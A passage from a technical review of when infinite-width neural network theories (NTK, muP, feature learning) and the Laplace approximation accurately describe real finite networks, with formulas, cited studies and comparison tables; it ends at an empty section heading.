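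Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found an exact formula for this effect in linear recurrent networks, which have no nonlinear function. The weights are complex Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. For a starting signal with an average squared length of 1 per neuron, the infinite-width theory predicts that this average stays at 1 forever. Expanding the exact formula instead gives

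1 + (t + 2)(t + 1)t(t − 1)/(24m²) + …

after t steps. For a fixed number of steps this correction is of order 1/m², so it looks even safer than the 1/m corrections above. But it grows as the fourth power of t, and the real expansion parameter is t²/m. The infinite-width prediction holds while t is much smaller than √m and fails once t is comparable to it. If t = c√m and m is large, the average squared signal is

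(2/c²) sinh(c²/2),

which is 4% too high at c = 1, 81% too high at c = 2 and ten times too high at c = 3.

At a width of 10,000, √m is only 100. The table compares Seleznova's formula with a feedforward ReLU network of the same width. The infinite-width theory predicts an average of 1 and a relative variance of 0 in every row.

| Layers or steps | Feedforward: average squared signal | Feedforward: relative variance | Recurrent: average squared signal |
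|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.16 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.65 | about 10¹⁹ |

The feedforward network's relative variance reaches 1 only at about 1,400 layers, and at 10,000 layers, where k = m, it is about 147. Few people would build a plain network that deep, but a recurrent network takes one step for every item in its input, and a sequence of 1,000 items is ordinary.

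Simulations with 100,000 samples matched Seleznova's formula at several widths. The formula is exact only for linear networks with complex weights, but the problem seems at least as bad in other recurrent networks. Seleznova proved that the average signal is at least as large with real Gaussian weights, and in simulations it grew even faster with ReLU. Feedforward versions of the same networks, which used new weights at each step, stayed close to the predicted average.

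These are averages over initializations, and a few extreme networks may account for much of the 10¹⁹, so a typical network's signal could be far smaller. The result also depends on the weights starting as independent Gaussians. Linear recurrences are the core of state-space models, a family of long-sequence models that compete with transformers, but these models often start with specially structured weights. It is still unknown for how many steps the infinite-width prediction stays accurate with those weights.

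## Do infinite-width theories still describe networks after training?

In one infinite-width theory, a network's internal representations stay fixed during training. Training then becomes a linear problem with an exact solution, but the theory describes most practical networks poorly. A second theory, in which the representations change, describes them better. Networks of ordinary width follow it closely on easy tasks, but on harder ones, such as language modeling, they deviate from it more as training continues.

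### Training with a fixed kernel

Suppose a network with output f(x) trains on n samples with targets yᵢ, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of this loss. If the step is small, the output at any input x changes by

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here Θ(x, xᵢ), the NTK entry for x and xᵢ, is the inner product of the parameter gradients of f(x) and f(xᵢ). This equation holds at any width.

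The difficulty is that Θ itself depends on the parameters, which change at every step. If Θ stayed constant, the equation would be linear. The n training errors would split into n independent combinations, the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix of NTK entries, and each would shrink as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. A combination with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. If the output starts at zero, the fully trained network predicts

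f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets. Computing this takes the solution of n linear equations and no training at all.

### Why the kernel can stay constant

Whether Θ stays constant at infinite width depends on how the weights and learning rate scale with m. Take a network with one hidden layer and an adjustable factor γ:

f(x) = (1/(γm)) [v₁ φ(u₁x) + … + v_m φ(u_m x)],

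where φ is the nonlinear function. The weights start as random numbers of order 1, and the learning rate is proportional to γ²m. In the version of their paper published in 2024, the authors of the finite-width study *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan, use this factor to move between the two limits. It works as follows:

- Each weight affects only one of the m terms, so its gradient is of order 1/(γm).
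- Multiplying by the learning rate, each weight moves by an amount of order γ.
- The m movements together change the output by m × γ × 1/(γm), which is of order 1.

The output therefore changes at about the same speed for any γ, while each weight moves by an amount proportional to γ. The NTK theory sets γ = 1/√m. At infinite width, each weight then moves by an infinitesimal amount, but there are enough weights for their combined movement to fit the data. The hidden neurons' responses and the NTK stay the same during this process, which researchers call lazy training.

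If γ stays fixed as m grows, each weight moves by an amount of order 1 at every width, and the NTK changes during training even in the infinite-width limit. The factor in front of the sum is then proportional to 1/m instead of 1/√m. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says this change in scaling replaces the fixed-representation limit with a feature-learning limit, also called the mean-field limit.

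A linear network (φ(z) = z) with a single training sample shows how much this matters. Let the input and target both be 1, let the output start at zero, and let K be the NTK multiplied by the learning rate, with a starting value of 2. For small steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations reduce to f growing at rate K(1 − f) and K growing at rate 4γ²f(1 − f). Dividing one by the other gives K dK = 4γ² f df, so

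K = 2√(1 + γ²f²).

The table gives the growth in K by the time f reaches 1.

| Width m | Lazy scaling (γ = 1/√m) | Feature-learning scaling (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 41% |

For a network with γ = 1, the fixed-kernel theory is wrong by the same amount at every width. A 1/m correction wouldn't fix this error, because the correction vanishes as the network widens. The theory has the wrong limit for this network, although it is an excellent approximation for the one in the middle column.

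### Kernels against real networks

The main early test of the fixed-kernel theory was *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, which Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues at Google published in 2020. They compared finite networks with the exact infinite-width predictors for the same architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. One architecture was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were eight-layer convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Their width is the number of filters, or channels, per layer, which was 512 here. One version flattened its final layer into a long list of numbers, and the other averaged each channel over all positions (pooling).

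In the baseline comparison, the finite networks were trained with a small constant learning rate and no regularization. The kernels were more accurate than the fully connected and flattened convolutional networks, but less accurate than the convolutional networks with pooling.

Lee and colleagues then averaged the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds. This closed the gap for fully connected networks, which suggests that they had fallen short of the kernel mainly because of random variation between seeds, an ordinary finite-width correction. Averaging put pooled convolutional networks even further ahead of the best kernels. Their accuracy also rose steadily with width over the range tested, even though the infinite-width kernel was less accurate than the 512-channel network. If these networks approach the kernel at all, they start to do so only beyond practical widths.

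Two common training choices broke the agreement even in wide networks:

- **Large learning rates.** Below a critical learning rate, a wide network behaves like its linearized version. Above it, the network can leave its starting region for one where the loss is less sharply curved. Larger rates improved accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases, and by about five for one type of flattened convolutional network.
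- **Weight decay.** This shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The corresponding regularizer in the kernel theory pulls the weights toward their initial values instead of toward zero, so the two favor different solutions. Weight decay added one or two points for every architecture. Combined with early stopping, it added a further 10 to 15 for flattened convolutional networks, enough to overtake the kernels.

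Practitioners routinely use both, so the theory was least accurate for the training people actually do. The NTK was also usually less accurate than a simpler kernel that corresponds roughly to training only the last layer. If the NTK captured what the earlier layers gain from training, we would expect it to be more accurate than the simpler kernel.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) cites several studies that found the NTK limit inadequate for realistic deep networks, including *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022).

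Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel directly in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*. They trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell airplanes from frogs. They then measured the total change in the NTK matrix from before to after training, and its rotation, which ignores any change in overall size. They measured rotation separately because it changes which function the network learns, while multiplying the kernel by a constant only changes the speed of learning.

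Rotation generally increased with the depth-to-width ratio, even with a small initial weight variance, for which the untrained NTK was nearly identical across seeds. At 256 channels, greater depth increased the rotation tenfold but barely changed the variation between seeds. A kernel that varies little between seeds before training can therefore still rotate during training. However, deep networks with this small variance train slowly, so some of the extra rotation may come from the extra training steps.

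Matveev and colleagues found that when the depth-to-width ratio was small, the convolutional kernels kept roughly the same direction, but their size changed by an amount comparable to the kernel itself. In fully connected networks with the same number of inputs per neuron, the kernel stayed nearly constant, at least with larger initial variances. They used only one simple task and three seeds per setting, but their results agree with the 2020 finding that the fixed-kernel theory suits fully connected networks better than convolutional ones.

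Even where the lazy limit is the right one, explicit bounds on its error for trained finite-width networks remain scarce, as *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) notes. Without such bounds, the theory's formulas can't give reliable uncertainty estimates for a particular network, which would be one of their main practical uses.

Simon and colleagues compare the infinite-width limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which works well for finite volumes of real gas. They conclude that the NTK limit is probably the wrong one to study, because representations in that limit barely change during training. They add that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

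### Feature learning at infinite width

Keeping γ fixed is enough for a network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks need a rule for every layer, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu supplied in 2021 with the maximal update parametrization (μP). It sets the initial weights and learning rates so that the change in every layer's representations neither vanishes nor explodes as width grows.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for Adam, a version of gradient descent that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. A hidden neuron multiplies each of m incoming signals of order 1 by a weight and adds up the products. The initial weights have random signs and a typical size of 1/√m, so the products mostly cancel and their sum is of order √m × 1/√m = 1.

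The gradient for each of those weights is proportional to the signal that the weight multiplies, so the changes to the weights line up with the signals and their effects add instead of canceling. At width 10,000, changes with random signs would alter the sum by about 100η, but perfectly aligned ones alter it by 10,000η. To keep the effect the same at every width, μP makes the hidden layers' learning rate proportional to 1/m. This scaling depends on the assumption of alignment, which fails for much of a language model's training.

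### How wide does a network have to be?

Vyas and colleagues tested whether μP networks of practical size behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained networks of many widths, mostly without repeating data, and compared their losses, predictions on individual examples and internal representations. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so they used the widest network they trained as a stand-in and checked that the differences between successive widths shrank.

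| Task | Network | Width needed for near-agreement | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | Residual | About 128 | One pass through the data |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Residual | About 512 | Four passes, with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | Transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

All of these widths are within the range that practitioners use. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

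Matching loss curves are fairly weak evidence, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different examples. On CIFAR-5m, however, networks of different widths also gave similar scores to the correct answer on individual test images throughout training. Their internal signals agreed too. In one layer of the residual networks, the distribution of signals across neurons changed from Gaussian before training to clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, but it was nearly the same at every width. The fixed-kernel theory can't account for this because it doesn't include such a change.

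The agreement was weaker on harder tasks. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss curves of networks of different widths coincided early in training, then the narrower networks fell behind. Wider networks kept up with the widest one for longer. The same happened with versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on web text. No single width is therefore "effectively infinite", because the required width grows with the length of training.

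Vyas and colleagues averaged over seeds to split the gap into variance between seeds and bias, which is the extra loss of narrow networks that remains after averaging. In the narrower networks the bias was much larger than the variance, so correcting the theory only for random variation would miss most of the error. A single wide network also outperformed an average of many narrow ones.

They traced the bias to the directions in which networks learn quickly. In small lazy networks learning a polynomial, width barely affected the eigenvalues of the average NTK but did change its eigenvectors. In narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar pattern.

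Convergence was worse when data were repeated. When the networks made many passes over 200,000 images, their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, although their test losses did. When half the labels were randomized, some averages of narrower networks had lower test loss than averages of wider ones.

These comparisons also can't fully establish that a limit exists, because steps can keep shrinking while their total grows without bound, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Vyas and colleagues' best evidence against this is that the losses fitted a power law in width plus a constant. The exponent was well above zero, although it was not the exponent of 1 that a first correction in 1/m would give.

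### Calculating the finite-width correction

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated this first correction for feature-learning networks in 2023. The simplest case is a lazy network with one training sample. Its error after time t is ye^(−Kt), where K differs slightly between seeds, with mean λ and variance κ/m. A small change in K changes the error by −yte^(−λt) times that amount, so the variance of the error between seeds is

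(κ/m) y²t² e^(−2λt).

The variance between networks' predictions on the training sample is zero at the start, peaks at t = 1/λ and returns to zero once every network has fitted the sample. A comparison made only at the end of training would miss this variance, but the variance of predictions on new inputs doesn't return to zero.

With feature learning, the kernel's variation between seeds affects the errors, which then affect the kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the equations for this feedback in several simple cases. Their solutions closely matched the results from 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on one sample. More feature learning made the trained networks' predictions vary less between seeds, so a feature-learning network can be closer to its infinite-width limit than a lazy network is to the lazy limit. Large learning rates were also less of a problem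 than for the fixed-kernel theory. With 500 neurons, the infinite-width equations still described the average kernel when it grew to the edge of instability and oscillated there.

The size of the training set was a bigger problem. In a linear network with one hidden layer of width m, trained on n mutually uncorrelated samples, the variance is of order n/m, and the first correction stops being accurate once n is comparable to m. If the network sees each sample only once, the ratio becomes the input dimension divided by m. For a network of width 128 on CIFAR-5m, that would be 3,072/128 = 24, yet Vyas and colleagues found close agreement at this width. The linear model is probably pessimistic for images because its inputs vary equally in all directions, while real images vary mostly in a few.

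Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Even after averaging over seeds, narrower networks learned more slowly. The speed at which the averaged loss fell was linear in 1/m for wide networks, as expected, but departed from the line below a width of about 100. With only 64 training images, the line fitted well. This supports the idea that more data makes higher-order corrections important in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones.

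The full calculation is impractical for real networks because it involves a matrix whose number of entries grows as the fourth power of both the number of training steps and the number of samples. With 100 of each, the matrix has about 10¹⁶ entries.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that the feature-learning limit describes wide convolutional networks on simple tasks like CIFAR-10 but overestimates performance when there is much more data than the model can absorb, as in large language models. The limit holds the batch size and number of steps fixed while width goes to infinity. The paper relaxes this assumption for linear networks, where it can calculate the effect of the ratio of samples seen to width.

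### Letting depth grow as well

The feature-learning limit can also include depth, at least for residual networks whose updates are scaled down as the number of layers grows. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) studies a complication that training introduces because gradient descent sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Treating the backward weights as a fresh random copy causes an approximation error that vanishes at infinite width before training, but no longer vanishes after a single training step.

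With updates scaled by 1/√k, however, the extra term is of order 1/k² per layer, or 1/k over all k layers, so it disappears as depth grows. On CIFAR-10, the squared gap between finite networks and the limit shrank roughly as 1/k + 1/m, both before training and after 30 passes through the data. The proof takes width to infinity before depth and assumes a fixed number of training steps, with one image per step. It doesn't cover transformers or Adam.

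*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) removes the restriction on the order of the limits. It proves that training converges as depth, the width inside each block and the width of the signal between blocks all grow, across a broad range of proportions. The error rates it derives match those seen in experiments. It also holds the training time and number of samples fixed.

Zhang and Hayou measured how quickly their linear residual networks approached the joint limit. The error fell roughly as 1/√m with width m throughout the 15 training steps. After the first few steps, it fell roughly as 1/k with depth k, faster than the 1/√k they could prove. So width is likely to be the main source of error for such networks at realistic sizes. But 15 steps is a tiny fraction of a normal training run.

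### Learning rates that carry over to wider models

Tuning the learning rate provides a more practical test. Finding the best rate for a large model by trial and error is very expensive, so developers often find it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. If both networks are close to the same infinite-width limit, their best learning rates should be nearly the same, once the scaling rule for each layer accounts for width.

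*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that in linear networks, the best learning rate tends to a nonzero constant as width grows under μP, but not under standard or NTK scaling. In practice, learning rate transfer under μP often works well, and many developers of large language models use some version of μP.

This is only indirect evidence for the limit, because the best learning rate can converge too slowly to be useful, and it can carry over for reasons unrelated to the theory.

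Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast the best learning rate must converge for transfer to be worthwhile. Suppose that as the width m grows, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as m^(−α), and the gap between the best learning rate and its limit shrinks as m^(−β). Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the narrow model's best learning rate in a large model raises the loss by about m^(−2β). Transfer is worthwhile if this increase shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires 2β > α. The existence of the limit guarantees only that 2β is at least α. When 2β = α, tuning a narrow model is asymptotically no better than tuning the large one directly.

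They also found an example in which learning-rate transfer fails under μP. They trained one-hidden-layer networks on an artificial task whose target depended on a few directions in the input. The learning rate that was best up to width 8,192 was clearly far from optimal for wider networks. Over any ordinary range of widths, the best learning rate would have appeared to have converged.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that learning rates usually transfer across widths because most of the fall in loss comes from a few leading directions in each weight matrix, which behave almost identically at every width and determine the best learning rate. In their account, the remaining directions explain why wider networks do better but hardly affect the best learning rate. In transformers trained with Adam, the leading directions did reduce the loss by nearly the same amount across widths. The pattern was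 weaker for Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads its progress over more directions. If this explanation is right, successful transfer shows that part of the network has converged to its infinite-width limit, while the rest may still be far from it.

### Is μP's theory the reason for transfer?

Two recent studies of language models cast doubt on the standard explanation. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested μP's assumption that weight changes line up with incoming signals. In LLaMA-style transformers with up to a billion parameters, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training.

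The reason is the batch size. Each step combines the gradients of many tokens, and the change that one token causes interferes with the others. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, B tokens produce interference about √(B/m) times as large as a token's own effect. The infinite-width limit assumes that B is much smaller than m, but in these experiments B was about a million and m was at most a few thousand. With m = 2,048, the interference would be about 23 times as large as the token's own effect. Early in training the gradients are strongly correlated, which explains why the assumption holds at first.

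Once alignment has broken down, wide and narrow networks need weight changes of about the same size relative to their weights, which weight decay can provide. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the relative size of the changes eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative changes end up four times smaller, as the theory prescribes, and transfer works badly. If λ is multiplied by 16, the relative changes end up the same at both widths, and transfer works well.

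Transfer worked when weight decay overrode μP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues argue that the scaling helps mainly by keeping the first steps small, like the warmup period that developers already use. In some experiments, a longer warmup of the right shape worked nearly as well without μP. They also found that residual image networks didn't need the extra warmup.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced nearly all of μP's advantage to a different detail, the learning rate of the embedding layer, which stores m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For transformers trained with AdamW, μP differs from a standard setup in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of these differences at widths from 128 to 2,048.

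The standard setup scales every layer's learning rate by 1/m, where m is the network's width. The hidden layers need this because they sum m terms, but the embedding layer only looks up a vector, so its learning rate becomes far too small in wide models, which made training unstable. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard setup transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP brought the instability back. Each configuration was run with only one seed, so small differences between the other configurations may be noise.

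The two explanations are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Kosson and colleagues left the embedding layer's learning rate unscaled throughout and changed how the hidden layers scaled. Kalra and Barkeshli scaled the hidden layers by 1/m throughout and changed the embedding layer. The studies differ on weight decay, which Kalra and Barkeshli found unnecessary for reliable transfer in the most stable setups. But neither study supports the idea that transfer works because real language models stay close to the infinite-width limit throughout training.

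Whether learning rates transfer also depends on the architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that they don't transfer in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights and signals at a fixed length, but do in a modified version with different scaling rules. The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about when learning rates transfer across depth.

The biggest gap in the theory probably concerns the length of training. Developers typically train larger models on more data, often in proportion to the number of parameters. With a fixed batch size, a network twice as wide then trains for four times as many steps, whereas μP's derivation holds the number of steps fixed as width grows. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that transfer under μP works mainly early in training and needs adjustments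 to weight decay in longer runs. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when data grew with model size, the usual rule for scaling weight decay made transfer less robust, and they found no rule that fully fixed the problem. Theorists have started to analyze width and training length growing together, but *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies shallow linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

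## When is the Laplace approximation accurate for a neural network?

Unlike the infinite-width theories, the Laplace approximation relies on a limit in which the network stays fixed and the amount of data grows, so that the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around one setting of the parameters. For smooth models with a single posterior peak, it is generally accurate once the number of data points n is much larger than d², where d is the number of parameters. Ordinary networks are trained on far too little data to meet this condition and usually violate the other assumptions too, so the existing theorems don't cover them. A modified version still often gives useful error bars, but for reasons that have little to do with the large-data limit.

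### From curvature to a marginal likelihood

Write the posterior as e^(−V(w)), up to a constant, where V(w) = nL(w) − ln π₀(w). At the peak ŵ the slope of V is zero, so the first varying term in its Taylor expansion is quadratic:

V(w) ≈ V(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

Here H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of V at the peak. Substituting this expression into e^(−V) gives a Gaussian centred at ŵ with covariance H⁻¹.

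The same step approximates the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data averaged over its prior. Bayesian statisticians use it to compare models. It is the integral of e^(−V), and the area under a Gaussian has a simple formula, so

ln p(data) ≈ −nL(ŵ) + ln π₀(ŵ) + (d/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det H.

Suppose the prior for every parameter is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision λ, meaning variance 1/λ. The estimate becomes

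−nL(ŵ) − (λ/2)|ŵ|² − ½ Σ ln(1 + hᵢ/λ),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of nL, the curvature that the data contribute in each of d perpendicular directions. The last term is a charge for every direction in which the data have narrowed the distribution. If the posterior is 100 times narrower than the prior in some direction, hᵢ/λ is about 10,000 and the charge is 4.6. A direction that the data don't constrain costs nothing.

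If we keep only the terms of the Laplace approximation that grow with n, we get the Bayesian information criterion, −nL(ŵ) − (d/2) ln n. When the minimum is degenerate, singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient.

### What the formula assumes

The Laplace approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, but a neural network's posterior has many. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 neurons gives 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) copies of every peak. Ignoring the copies doesn't affect predictions, because they all give the same ones. Ignoring peaks that aren't copies is a bigger problem, because they can represent different solutions.

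*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of missing peaks in a model with one parameter w, which predicts sin(w) plus noise. The prior is uniform from −α to α. With α = 10π, the posterior typically has 20 equally high peaks and the Laplace approximation counts only one, so the estimated marginal likelihood is about 20 times too small. Widening the prior lowers the estimate further, although the true value barely changes.

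The curvature also has to be positive in every direction, or the Gaussian is infinitely wide in some direction. Even when the curvature is positive, the approximation can be inaccurate if the curvature is small. For example, suppose a "network" outputs the product of two weights, uv, with prior precision 1, and is fitted to 10,000 observations with unit noise and average 1. The data fix uv to within about 0.01 of 1, but u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ fit them equally well. The posterior therefore lies along the curve uv = 1 (and its mirror image, where both weights are negative), while the Laplace Gaussian, centred near (1, 1), spreads along the straight line tangent to that curve rather than along the curve itself.

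The Gaussian's standard deviation along the line is 0.71, and a step of length t lowers uv by t²/2, so the mean of uv under the Gaussian is 0.75. This is 25 standard errors from the value estimated from the data. More data won't fix this, because only the prior limits the spread in this direction. The ratio d²/n doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is only 0.0004 here.

Real networks have many such directions. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues note in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) that a network's Hessian is generally not positive definite, and that the Gaussian can put probability where the true posterior has almost none. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, as *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) does. This matrix uses only first derivatives of the network's output and never has negative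 curvature.

The expansion also assumes that training reached a peak of the posterior. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that this almost never happens in practice. In networks with normalization layers it can't happen, because shrinking the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but reduces the prior's penalty, so there is always a slightly better setting closer to zero.

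Finally, the accuracy of the Laplace approximation depends on how the parameters are expressed. For a density proportional to xⁿ e^(−x) with n = 10, the approximation underestimates the probability that x exceeds 25 by a factor of more than 500. When applied to ln x instead, it overestimates the same probability by a factor of about five. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) describes the same problem in neural networks, where the optimizer may reach any of several equivalent parameter settings, each with a different covariance.

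### How much data is enough?

Even when the assumptions hold, n must be large enough for the approximation to be accurate. For a long time, the best theorems required n to be much larger than d³. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) shows why this requirement was stricter than necessary.

If the parameters are rescaled so that the Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction, the cubic term that Laplace neglects has coefficients of order 1/√n, and a typical point lies about √d from the peak. Calculating the average square of the cubic term exactly shows that its typical size is at most of order d/√n, which is small when n is much larger than d². In the direction where the cubic term is largest, it would be of order d^1.5/√n at that distance, which is small only when n is much larger than d³, but a random point rarely lies in that direction.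 For a model with 100 parameters, using the typical size instead of the worst case lowers the required n from well over a million to well over ten thousand.

The result measures error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance has the same d/√n leading part and d²/n remainder as the error of a single average. In *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022) had already proved the d/√n rate, with bounds that a user can compute from the data and that don't require a concave log posterior. An upper bound leaves open the possibility that the error is smaller, but Katsevich proved that for an idealized logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, the distance is at least a constant times d/√n. A general theorem therefore can't guarantee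 a small distance under a condition weaker than d² ≪ n.

Some models need more, because the "constants" in these bounds can grow with d, as they may in a multinomial example that Katsevich works out. They also become very large when the curvature is close to zero in some direction, which is what went wrong with the two-weight network.

Knowing the leading part makes it possible to add it back. Katsevich multiplies the Gaussian by 1 + S, where S is a cubic polynomial built from the third derivatives. This skew correction lets the approximation lean to one side, as the true posterior usually does, and it moves the estimated mean by

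−½ H⁻¹⟨∇³V, H⁻¹⟩,

where the angle brackets mean summing the third derivatives against the entries of H⁻¹. For the curve above, this is the step from 10 to the correct mean of 11. The remaining error is of order d²/n. If d/√n is 0.1, the correction might reduce an error of 10% to about 1%. If d/√n is well above 1, the bound on what remains is larger than the bound on the original error, and there is no reason to expect an improvement.

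Another way to relax the condition is to count only the directions that the data determine. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, defines an effective dimension, which for the Gaussian prior used here is

p = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ).

A direction adds nearly 1 to p if the data contribute far more curvature than the prior, and nearly 0 if they contribute far less. So p can be small even when d is very large. The error is then of order √(p³/n). For events that are symmetric about the peak, the error from skew cancels, and the order is p³/n.

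A strong prior can make p much smaller than d, but the bound still requires p³ to be much smaller than the number of samples, as older bounds did for d³. With 50,000 samples, p has to be well below 37. Katsevich observes that in many standard problems p is of the same order as d. The main theorem also requires a concave log-likelihood, which networks don't have.

### The numbers for a small image classifier

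ResNet-20, a residual network that is tiny by current standards, has about 270,000 parameters. When it is trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, d/√n ≈ 1,200 and d²/n ≈ 1.5 million. Reducing d/√n to 0.1 would take about 7 trillion images.

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1,200 gives no information about the Laplace approximation's error. The matching lower bound is for particular models, and the approximation is much more accurate for others. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, V is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation is exact even with 270,000 parameters and a single data point.

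ResNet-20's posterior also has many peaks and nearly flat directions, so the theorem wouldn't apply even with 7 trillion images. The calculation shows that 50,000 images are too few to justify the approximation for this network by sample size alone. Any justification has to come from special properties of the network or from experiments.

H has 73 billion entries for this network. Researchers usually keep only its diagonal, or blocks that they can factor into smaller matrices, so an experiment that tests the Laplace approximation on a network also tests these shortcuts.

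### Why the linearized version predicts better

The obvious way to use the approximate posterior is to draw parameter settings from the Gaussian, run the network with each and average the predictions. This often works terribly. The alternative, linearized Laplace, uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the trained parameters:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ),

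where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.

In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. Each row below starts from the same kind of trained network. Lower is better for both log loss and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy).

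| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| Direct Laplace | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 |
| Direct Laplace with damping | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 |
| Linearized Laplace | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 |
| Linearized Laplace, Gaussian process form | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 |

Direct sampling ruined the classifier's predictions, and linearization fixed them. The two-weight network shows why. Under direct sampling, steps along the tangent line lowered uv from 1 to an average of 0.75. These steps have no first-order effect on uv, so the linearized model gives the correct mean of 1 and the correct standard deviation of about 0.01. The Gaussian is still just as wrong about the weights, but its errors are in directions that don't affect the linearized predictions.

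Immer and colleagues found something similar in a two-parameter classifier small enough for them to sample the true posterior. The Gaussian gave some probability to negative slopes, which the data ruled out. Samples with those slopes gave reversed predictions when used directly in the classifier, while the linearized predictions closely resembled those from the true posterior.

Another, more principled explanation is that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearized model. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that the resulting Gaussian is therefore the correct posterior for that model and should be paired with its predictions. For regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the match is exact and the d²/n error disappears, but treating the network as linear in its parameters introduces a different error. The fixed-kernel theory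 of wide networks also assumes linearity, but here the kernel comes from the trained network and so includes whatever features it has learned.

In the table, the linearized method does less well on uncertainty. Its log loss is barely better than the plain network's, and its calibration error is worse. The version with good calibration is a Gaussian process that uses the full covariance on a subset of 3,200 images. Immer and colleagues attribute its advantage to the full covariance. If they are right, the shortcuts in H cause much of the remaining error. However, linearized Laplace did best at detecting images from a different dataset.

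*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes direct Laplace as severely underfitting and linearization as the consistent choice.

### Comparison with long sampling runs

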